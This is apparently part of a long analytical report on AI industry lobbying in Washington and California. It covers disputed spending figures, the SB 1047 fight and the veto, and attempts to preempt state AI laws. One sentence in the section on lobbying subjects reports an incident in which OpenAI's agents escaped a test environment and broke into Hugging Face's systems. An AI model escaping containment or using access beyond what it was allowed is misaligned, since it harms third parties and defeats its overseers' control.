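Sources differ on whether OpenAI spent $380,000 or about $260,000 on lobbying in 2023, and the lower figure is more credible. The higher figure comes from PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025), which cites the Financial Times. The lower one comes from subtracting the 2024 and 2025 totals from the $5.01 million that the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, counted for 2023 to 2025. Minkin's count of roughly $2 million from November 2023 to the end of 2024 implies nearly the same sum. The PYMNTS article also misreported OpenAI's total for all of 2024, $1.8 million, as its spending for the first half of 2025.

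Meta spent $26.29 million on federal lobbying in 2025, a figure sometimes listed under 2024. It disclosed $24.4 million for 2024, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Meta, TikTok Fuel Advocacy As Lobbies Eye New Tax, Trade Fights* (2025). Axios (2025) put the 2024 total at $24.2 million.

Sources also differ on when Anthropic began lobbying. Issue One says it began in March 2024, when the company registered its in-house staff, but Axios had already found that Anthropic spent at least $50,000 on lobbying in the third quarter of 2023.

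### How much lobbying concerns AI

Spending totals for a few companies leave out most of the organisations that lobby on AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that lobbying firms received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the fourth quarter. Their total since the start of 2023 was nearly $300 million.

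Bloomberg Government searched the reports for words such as "AI", "GPU", "robotics" and "big data", and counted the whole payment whenever a report matched. This overstates spending on AI lobbying when the client also lobbied on other issues, such as taxes or trade. The totals also leave out the reports that companies file for their own staff, which understates it. Most of Meta's $26.29 million probably falls outside the $130 million for this reason, but the two figures partly overlap, so they cannot be added together.

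The figures for Andreessen Horowitz show how much is missing. Bloomberg Government put the firm's spending on outside lobbyists at $1 million in 2025, up more than 220 percent, which implies about $310,000 for all of 2024. The firm reported more than that in the last quarter of 2024 alone.

Issue One's totals have the opposite bias. They include in-house spending, but they cover every subject on which a company lobbied. Its count for large technology firms rose 15 percent, from $61.5 million in 2024 to $71 million in 2025, mostly because it added Nvidia and OpenAI. Spending by the original six (Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft, ByteDance, Snap and X) rose less than 3 percent, to about $63 million. For the first half of 2026, Issue One counted $41.8 million for 11 companies and their trade associations, 10 percent more than the same organisations had spent a year earlier.

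Counts of organisations disagree as well:

| Count | Period | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSecrets | 2023 | 458 |
| OpenSecrets | 2024 | 648 |
| Financial Times | First half of 2025 | More than 500 |
| OpenSecrets | 2025 | 774 |
| Public Citizen | 2025 | More than 1,000 |

Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying* reports the OpenSecrets figure for 2025. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, published its count in *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026). Tanglis and O'Grady searched for autonomous vehicles and data centres as well as AI, which probably explains part of the difference. They also found 3,570 lobbyists who had worked on these subjects at least once during 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists. This total counts lobbyists who spent a single afternoon on AI the same as those who worked on nothing else. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had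 the most lobbyists, 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. Andreessen Horowitz had 42, far more than its spending would suggest.

Not all of these organisations shared the AI companies' aims. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wanted stronger copyright protection against AI developers, paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025. The songwriters' body ASCAP paid outside lobbyists more than Anthropic did, according to Bloomberg Government. The sports leagues and Coca-Cola also listed AI among their lobbying subjects in 2023. The same counts include advocates of safety rules, though corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82 percent of the lobbyist–client pairings that Tanglis and O'Grady found.

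### What the reports leave out

All these totals are less informative because they aren't broken down by subject. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 gives a single sum of $890,000, rounded to the nearest $10,000, for AI, cloud computing, cybersecurity, copyright and privacy.

The problem is worse for the larger companies. Meta's *Lobbying Report* (2025), which covers April to June, lists "continued conversations on Artificial Intelligence" alongside privacy, child safety, encryption and online advertising. Elsewhere in the report, Meta lists foreign taxes on digital services, visas for skilled workers and undersea cables. Meta also names a bill to protect AI whistleblowers but does not say whether it supported or opposed the bill.

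Companies may choose among three accounting methods. OpenAI and Anthropic use the definitions in the Lobbying Disclosure Act. Nvidia uses a tax code definition that also covers state lobbying and some appeals to the public, and treats contacts with federal agencies differently. The same activities could therefore produce different totals for Nvidia and Anthropic.

For the third quarter of 2026, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, put the combined spending of Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI at about $7.5 million, while the companies' own reports add up to $5.79 million. The difference in accounting methods cannot explain this gap, although Infobae attributed the gap to it. The method affects the amount each company reports, and those amounts total $5.79 million whichever method each company used.

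Double counting is a likelier cause. A company that reports for itself must include what it pays outside lobbying firms, and those firms report the same money as income. For example, Anthropic's outside firm Aquia Group reported $240,000 over four filings, according to Congress.wiki. Anthropic's own totals should already include that money, so adding Aquia's reports to them would count it twice. The Nvidia figures that Infobae published alongside POGO's analysis are too high in the same way. They show $6 million for 2025, while Issue One found $4.95 million, and $6.04 million for the first nine months of 2026, while the company reported $4.69 million. Double counting remains an inference, but $5.79 million is the safer number.

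Sources also disagree by smaller amounts because of subsidiaries. Alphabet files through several companies. Issue One put its total for the first quarter of 2026 at $4.13 million, while Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) counted only Google and reported $2.9 million. For Microsoft's second quarter, Issue One reported about $3 million and The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) reported $2.69 million. Microsoft's first-quarter figure in the table, $2.4 million, is derived from The Next Web's lower count, so the apparent rise between the two quarters is partly due to the difference in counts.

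Some spending on influence does not appear in lobbying reports. The AI defence company TurbineOne pays the lobbying firm Forbes Tate for advice on its message, but Forbes Tate is not registered to lobby for TurbineOne, and the fees are not public.

### What the companies lobbied on

Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told the Financial Times that several kinds of policy affect AI companies at once. Their products are subject to export controls, their data centres need power and permits, the government buys from them, and injured users might sue them. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said in the same report that the companies were lobbying for government support as much as against regulation (summarised in PYMNTS, *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC*, 2026). Much of this lobbying would have happened without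 any safety movement, and is better described as ordinary lobbying than as counter-mobilization.

The subjects OpenAI lobbied on moved closer to safety over time. ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC* lists bills that an outside firm followed for the company, which covered AI research funding, deceptive election material and risk management. By the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI was discussing cybersecurity tests for its most advanced models, government oversight of safety, and antitrust protection for competitors who share information. Infobae connected the cybersecurity work with an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) pointed out that listing a subject does not establish whether a company is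 lobbying to accept new rules or to soften them.

Andreessen Horowitz's lobbying report for early 2025 covered open-source AI along with cryptocurrency, financial technology, tax and the annual defence bill. Cryptocurrency has been one of the firm's main interests, so its totals, though modest, overstate what it spent on AI lobbying.

The companies disagreed most clearly over export controls on advanced chips. Nvidia wants to sell its chips to customers in China. In its report for the last quarter of 2025, which Quiver Quantitative excerpted, it listed the Chip Security Act, a bill to make exporters verify where their chips end up. Anthropic, which has publicly called for tighter controls, listed the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to give Congress a say over chip sales to rival countries. Both companies reported spending on "export controls", so an industry-wide total would combine money spent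 toward opposite goals. Anthropic's position also suits its business, because controls slow the Chinese developers it competes with.

State laws also divided the industry. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026) reports that Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz opposed state AI rules. Federal bills to override such rules gave them a reason to lobby Congress on the issue. Munis reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill to shield frontier developers from liability for certain disasters, while Anthropic supported one in the state that would require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The federal figures exclude both companies' spending in Illinois.

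### Anthropic's spending

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, said of the third-quarter records that all the money was on the side of no regulation and no accountability. That claim is hard to defend for Anthropic, which had publicly supported rules on AI safety standards and export controls. Both were among the subjects it lobbied on in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Anthropic reported $5.64 million of the $14.08 million that it, OpenAI and Nvidia together spent in the first nine months of 2026, so treating the whole sum as opposition to safety rules could misclassify as much as 40 percent of it.

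Anthropic's $5.64 million should not be counted as spending by safety advocates either. The company spent $1.56 million in the first quarter of 2026, up from $360,000 a year earlier, while it was in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models. Its report for that quarter lists defence procurement, supply chain risk and the Pentagon's acceptable use policy, alongside energy infrastructure and permits. Three of the seven lobbyists it named were new. One had been the White House's liaison to the Senate and another a special assistant at the Defense Department, similar to the people defence contractors used to hire. A good part of the increase may have gone towards protecting Anthropic's government business.

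Anthropic's interests may have conflicted with stricter control on some safety questions. In June 2026 the government halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model because of cybersecurity concerns, and federal rules on releasing new models became one of the industry's main lobbying subjects. The company could, without contradiction, support safety standards in general and still ask officials for a faster or narrower review of its own products.

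## The fight over California's SB 1047, 2023 to 2024

An industry campaign is a counter-mobilization only if it responds to another campaign. Opponents of AI regulation often claim that safety advocates moved first, and in Washington the dates partly support that claim. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave $55 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, before it launched in 2019. OpenAI and Anthropic reported no federal lobbying until 2023. But Google, Meta and Microsoft had large Washington offices long before anyone proposed a law on catastrophic AI risk.

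### The dispute over Open Philanthropy's fellows

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* brought wide attention to the advocates' money in October 2023. Open Philanthropy gets most of its funds from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2022 it set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Politico described as effectively Open Philanthropy's creation. At the time of the article, Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer relied most on three senators for AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for advanced AI, had a Horizon fellow who came straight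 from OpenAI.

Some critics objected to the fellows' subject. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of human extinction would draw attention away from bias, misinformation and privacy, where AI was already doing harm. Others objected to the donors' business ties. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and one of Open Philanthropy's senior staff sat on Anthropic's board. A licensing law might have protected both companies from smaller rivals. Tim Stretton of POGO argued that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder had a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

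Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that the organization played no active part in choosing or placing fellows, and that its employee on Anthropic's board had no financial stake in the company. He also argued that rules for the largest models would burden rich companies and spare start-ups. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. In a 2022 document, however, Open Philanthropy described the fellowship as open to people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also promised ideological diversity.

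The charge of self-interest is weaker than the charge of concentrated influence. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing in June 2023, which would be odd if the company were using donors to obtain it. But one couple's fortune paid for many of the people who informed Congress about a new subject, which would be a fair concern whatever the couple's motives. Lazzaro (2023) went further in a Fortune newsletter and called the influence covert, although Politico had found many of the placements on Horizon's own website.

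A critic in Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* called the money for AI fellows and staff "overwhelmingly lopsided". That may well have been true of fellowships. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $540,000 on federal lobbying in 2023, while Open Philanthropy gave the RAND Corporation, a think tank, $5.5 million in April 2023 alone to study risks from advanced AI. Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft spent about $44 million on lobbying that year, but that covered every subject from taxes to privacy. Which side had more money therefore depends on how much of the $44 million one attributes to AI, and on whether research grants are comparable to lobbying spending.

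### What the bill required

According to the reference article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, state senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat who ran for Congress in 2026, first proposed an AI safety law in September 2023. He introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. In Sacramento, a bill's sponsors are outside groups that help write and promote it. SB 1047 had three: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action, and Encode Justice, a youth group. Open Philanthropy had given the Center for AI Safety $5.2 million in late 2022, but the Action Fund is the Center's separate political arm, so the grant is not evidence of who paid for the campaign.

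The final text appears in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). The bill covered a model only if training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million. Fine-tuning (additional training of an existing model) created a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the operation thresholds but not the dollar amounts.

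The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", defined as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or disasters of similar severity. A cyberattack on critical infrastructure qualified if it caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write and publish a safety protocol. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent such harm. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Independent auditors would check compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have 72 hours to report safety incidents to the attorney general. The bill also protected whistleblowers and required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power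 to train a covered model.

If a violation caused injury, property damage, or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, in addition to any damages a court might award.

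The bill changed a good deal on its way through the legislature. The table draws on the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) for March, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) for June, and AGORA's copy for the final text.

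| Provision | March 2024 | June 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar expected performance | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Same, with a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning |
| Duty before training | Certify, under penalty of perjury, whether the model is safe | Protocol giving "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | Protocol based on "reasonable care" |
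| State oversight | New Frontier Model Division | Division under a five-member board | Nine-member board, no Division |
| Independent audits | Optional | Compulsory from 2028 | Compulsory from 2026 |

The amendments tightened some requirements on developers and loosened others. They made audits compulsory and then moved the start date two years earlier, but the change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" made the main duty easier to meet.

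### The campaign against it

Trade associations were the first to oppose the bill. By April 2024, its opponents included the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, and a coalition of business associations. For its June hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 19 opponents and 39 supporters. Neither list was a good measure of public opinion. The opponents included a roadwork safety group, the Flasher Barricade Association, and the California Land Title Association, which had little to do with training AI models, while the supporters included student groups and a marketing firm. No frontier developer appeared on either list, but Google and Meta belonged to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which opposed the bill.

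Investors took the dispute to the public that month. Partners at Andreessen Horowitz attacked the bill in podcasts and posts. Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, organised a letter from founders warning that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee how others would misuse their software. Wiener answered both firms in an open letter on 1 July and called the jail claim false. This was the investors' first campaign against a state AI bill. It looks like counter-mobilization because it began within months of the bill's introduction, opposed a specific demand from safety advocates, and appealed to the public as well as to legislators.

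The large developers wrote to Wiener directly. ThePrint reported that Google and Meta expressed concerns, and that Meta warned the bill would make California a worse place to develop and deploy AI. OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI and said the bill created legal uncertainty. In 2023, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to license AI companies, but Congress had passed no such law by the summer of 2024.

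In August the opposition spread to Democrats in Congress. On August 15, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, and seven other California Democrats urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. In a letter to the Assembly speaker four days later, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that new amendments had improved the bill but said substantial problems remained. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, also opposed it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), said the bill was premature and duplicated federal efforts.

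The bill also had well-known supporters, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who are among the most cited researchers in AI. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they and their colleagues described the bill as the bare minimum for effective regulation.

State filings don't show how much the campaign cost, because California's quarterly reports list the bills an organisation tried to influence but, like the federal reports, give a single spending total for all of them. A trade association's report also doesn't show which members wanted the work done.

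### Prison and open models

The warning about jail had some basis in early versions of the bill. The March version required a developer to certify its safety determination under penalty of perjury, which would expand the scope of that crime, according to the digest in an early copy of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024). Perjury is a felony in California, punishable by up to four years in prison. But it requires knowingly stating something untrue, so a developer who honestly misjudged a model would not have committed it. The March version also protected good-faith errors if the developer reported them promptly and stopped using the model.

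The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) was more careful in June, when it wrote of "potential criminal liability". The perjury clause was gone by August, and the final text, which went to the governor, set only civil penalties. An executive who lied to the state could still have faced prosecution under other laws. The claim that developers risked prison for failing to foresee misuse was wrong about every version of the bill.

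The argument about open models is harder to dismiss. An open model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download and alter it. The first of CalChamber's two complaints was that developers would have to build a shutdown switch into models they no longer controlled. The June amendments addressed this by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled, and the final text kept that limit.

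CalChamber's second complaint, that developers would be liable for what others did with their models, still largely applied to the June text. A developer remained responsible for copies that others had fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the bill's main computing threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which supported the bill, doubted that any developer could guarantee so much. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, and OpenAI's own guidance that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on roughly 200,000. If both figures are right, a user could begin to change the model's behaviour with about one 65-millionth as much text as OpenAI used to train it.

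The final wording on fine-tuned copies was muddled. Read literally, it made the original developer responsible for a lightly fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which was almost certainly not intended. But the bill still required the developer to explain how its tests dealt with later changes to the model, and barred it from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. A company that publishes a model's weights can no longer keep its safeguards in place or cut off a user, as it can with a closed model. The bill might therefore have made it unlawful to release very capable open models in California, though hobbyists and small start-ups could still have published theirs.

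Advocates might have considered that a success, since a dangerous model is hard to recall once thousands of people have copies. Opponents thought open models helped research and competition enough to justify more risk. Rewording the bill could not have settled that disagreement.

The Assembly committee admitted that a model just above the compute threshold of 10^26 operations might turn out to be harmless and that a smaller one might someday be capable of critical harm. Its amendments let the state update the threshold, but the bill would still have exempted a dangerous model that cost less than $100 million to train. The duty of "reasonable care" was also vague for a field with few settled safety tests. Courts apply that standard to other industries, but they usually have more experience of what can go wrong in them.

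### Anthropic's changing position

Anthropic first offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it, including by dropping the Frontier Model Division and limiting enforcement before any harm had occurred. In its letter to Newsom of 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the revised bill as halfway between its own proposal and the original. It now believed that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but it was not certain and still found some parts concerning or ambiguous.

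This was more favorable than anything Google, Meta or OpenAI had written, though it was not an endorsement. Anthropic had helped weaken a bill that safety groups sponsored, and the changes reduced its own legal exposure. But if Anthropic had only wanted to stop the bill, it would have had little reason to tell the governor in the final weeks that the bill would probably do more good than harm. The following year Anthropic supported SB 53, Wiener's narrower successor bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

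### The votes and the veto

SB 1047 won every recorded vote. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) gives the full history:

| Date in 2024 | Body | For–against |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9–0 |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11–0 |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5–0 |
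| 21 May | Full Senate | 32–1 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy Committee | 8–0 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9–1 |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11–3 |
| 28 August | Full Assembly | 48–16 |
| 29 August | Full Senate, on the Assembly's amendments | 30–9 |

Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* gave the Assembly vote as 41–9. That was probably an early count, because Assembly rules let members add their votes later in the day.

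Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether the system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do.

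Although he vetoed the bill, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and thought that a California-only law might well be justified, especially if Congress failed to act. He pointed out that he had signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the previous 30 days. TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reported that the state would convene experts, including the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, to develop workable safeguards. Li had criticised SB 1047 in August, and Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her start-up, World Labs. That connection should be disclosed, but many academics without such ties shared her concern about open research.

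Wiener called the veto a setback for oversight of large corporations and complained that Newsom faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. CalChamber (2024) thanked the governor and said the bill would have stifled innovation. Overriding the veto would have taken two-thirds of each chamber, including 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill had received there.

### How far industry pressure explains the outcome

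Industry's influence is easiest to document in the bill's wording. The Assembly privacy committee quoted CalChamber's complaint that developers had to judge a model's safety before they could train and test it, and then removed the exemption that depended on that judgement. It quoted CalChamber again before narrowing the shutdown requirement. Anthropic wrote that the legislature had adopted many of its amendments. Much of this was useful criticism of poor drafting, and the companies might have won the same changes with a well-argued letter and no campaign.

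The two Senate votes suggest that the campaign also reduced support for the bill. Between May and August the number of senators against it rose from one to nine, although most of the amendments in between had made the bill easier for developers to accept. The opponents' campaign could explain the change, but senators could also have taken their lead from Pelosi and Lofgren, or looked closely at the bill only once it became controversial.

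Newsom's veto is the hardest part to explain. His complaint about high-risk uses closely resembled CalChamber's objection in June that the bill regulated the technology instead of its risky applications. He may have taken the argument from the lobbyists or reached it through his own advisers. He also disagreed with the industry on important points. The U.S. Chamber considered the bill premature and wanted to leave regulation to the federal government, but Newsom was willing to have California act alone and worried that the bill left out smaller models.

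Early in his veto message, Newsom noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Their jobs and taxes gave him a reason to be careful before anyone lobbied him. Spending reports don't measure that kind of influence, and the companies would have had it without paying for a campaign. The bill's advocates had won passage in both chambers despite having less money than their opponents, though more money might have helped them put public pressure on Newsom.

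## Attempts in Washington to override state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

Newsom's veto ended SB 1047, but state legislatures kept writing AI bills. By May 2025, lawmakers in 45 states had considered nearly 600 that year, according to The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* (2025). Companies could fight these bills one legislature at a time or ask Congress to override them all at once. From May 2025, Republicans in Congress and the White House tried several ways to override state AI laws, usually with the industry's support. None of these attempts had produced a federal statute by early December 2026.

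### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans added a clause to President Trump's main tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, that would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". According to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*, the clause applied to both existing and new laws, on subjects such as hiring, housing and government benefits. Fortune (2025) reported that it surprised people who follow the technology industry and outraged state governments.

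The clause therefore covered much more than the safety advocates' demands. SB 1047 would have applied to a handful of developers, whereas the moratorium would also have stopped a state from enforcing special rules for the software landlords use to screen tenants. The moratorium set no federal rules to replace the state ones. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee and introduced the measure, said it was needed to resolve a patchwork of state regulation. The House passed the whole bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214 (Sullivan, 2025, *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause*).

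Trade associations did most of the visible lobbying. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules* summarises a Financial Times report that INCOMPAS, an association led by former congressman Chip Pickering, lobbied for the ban on behalf of members including Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also supported it. Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) called the ban a top priority for Meta and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, and described heavy industry lobbying of Congress in late June. Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, promoted the ban on social media, as did Palmer Luckey, who founded the defence company Anduril, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. White House technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios also spoke in favour of overriding state rules.

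AI companies disagreed about the moratorium. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued against it in the New York Times that June and asked for a federal transparency standard instead.

The bill's managers had to redesign the clause to comply with Senate rules. Republicans were using reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most legislation needs. The Byrd Rule keeps provisions that are mainly about something other than the budget out of such bills. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, turned the ban into a funding condition. States would have to observe a "temporary pause" on AI rules to stay eligible for additional money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, which pays for extending internet access. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement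 moratorium for now* reports that the Senate parliamentarian accepted this version.

The change solved the procedural problem but created a political one, because senators now had to worry about their states' broadband money. The amount at risk was disputed. Inside Privacy describes the initial condition as applying only to additional funds. The office of Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, claimed in the committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* that later wording put all $42 billion of the programme at risk.

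### Why the Senate removed it

By the end of June, 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states had opposed the moratorium. The conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress were also against it. Hendrix (2025), in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*, names consumer groups, unions, civil rights groups and faith-based organisations among the other opponents. California House Democrats wrote a letter against the moratorium, defending state laws such as one on telling patients when AI is used to communicate with them.

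Several Republican senators objected to the clause. Marsha Blackburn's state, Tennessee, had a new law protecting musicians from unauthorised AI imitation, and she and Josh Hawley of Missouri promised to remove the clause. Rick Scott of Florida wanted states to be able to "innovate", and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin thought a decade might be a little long. Cruz tried to reassure them with a revised text that let states keep "tech-neutral" laws, such as general consumer protection rules that happen to affect AI.

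Cruz and Blackburn then agreed on a shorter pause of five years, with exemptions for certain state laws. Blackburn withdrew from the deal during the all-night voting session, saying the compromise could still let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She wanted Congress to pass online safety and privacy laws before it blocked state ones. She and Cantwell offered an amendment to delete the moratorium, and the Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 on 1 July. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against it.

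The 99 votes to remove the moratorium overstate how unpopular it was. According to Politico's account, which Hendrix quotes, Cruz himself urged senators to remove it once the deal had collapsed, so some of those votes came from senators who had wanted it. The decisive opposition came from a few Republicans. Every Democrat opposed the tax bill, so Republicans could lose only three of their own senators, and at least four had expressed reservations about the moratorium. The bill passed without it by 51 to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie.

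This arithmetic explains much of why the better-funded side lost. A few Republicans could threaten a bill their leaders badly wanted, and the leaders had little reason to risk it for a clause about AI. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reported that the Republicans who balked thought their states already had valuable AI rules and disliked endangering popular internet grants. Donations and lobbying could not easily overcome either objection. The moratorium's supporters also asked senators to give up existing protections without offering a federal replacement.

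The opponents of overriding state laws did not depend on raising money. Governors and attorneys general have their own staff, direct access to senators and a constant interest in defending state powers. Safety advocates worried about catastrophic risk were one part of a coalition that mostly cared about children, consumers, artists and federalism. The coalition's victory is therefore weak evidence that safety advocates could beat the industry alone with a small budget, for instance on a bill that affected only frontier developers.

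The industry still had some influence. Within about six weeks, its supporters had moved a sweeping ban through the House and into the Senate's draft, with the backing of senior administration officials. They failed at the last stage, but some treated the defeat as a postponement, including Guthrie, who said, "We're still gonna work it."

### The defence bill and the executive order

In August, Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) reported that OpenAI, Meta and Google were again pressing the White House and Congress, after five states had passed significant AI laws. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans were again circulating preemption language by mid-November. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise considered adding it to the annual defence authorisation bill, and Trump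 publicly supported the idea.

Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than six decades. Sponsors of unrelated measures often try to attach them to it, because opponents would then have to vote against the whole bill to stop them. But the defence bill normally needs votes from both parties, including 60 in the Senate, and the attempt to add preemption met much the same bipartisan resistance as the moratorium. In early December Scalise conceded that the bill was the wrong place for preemption, and the final text left it out. The Senate never held a second vote like the one in July.

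On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes the order's other main provision, which imposed a version of Cruz's condition without an act of Congress. It made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for BEAD's non-deployment funds, the money left over after a state has paid for its networks.

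An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state statute. The task force has to persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued that the president had no authority to eliminate state laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly preempt a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the commission had no such power either.

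States could still back down rather than fight. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's AI law, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a milder one before any court had ruled. Colorado's leaders had doubted the original law for some time, so the lawsuits may only have hastened the change. In Utah, the administration called a Republican's AI safety bill "unfixable" in a February letter, and the bill died in the state Senate after clearing a House committee without dissent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

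### Build American AI's advertising

In November 2025, while Republicans were considering the defence bill, Build American AI, the nonprofit in the industry-backed Leading the Future network, announced a $10 million advertising campaign to persuade voters to support a national AI framework. The announced budget was more than OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on federal lobbying in 2025, which was about $6.1 million. FEC reports are unlikely to show how much of the budget the group spent.

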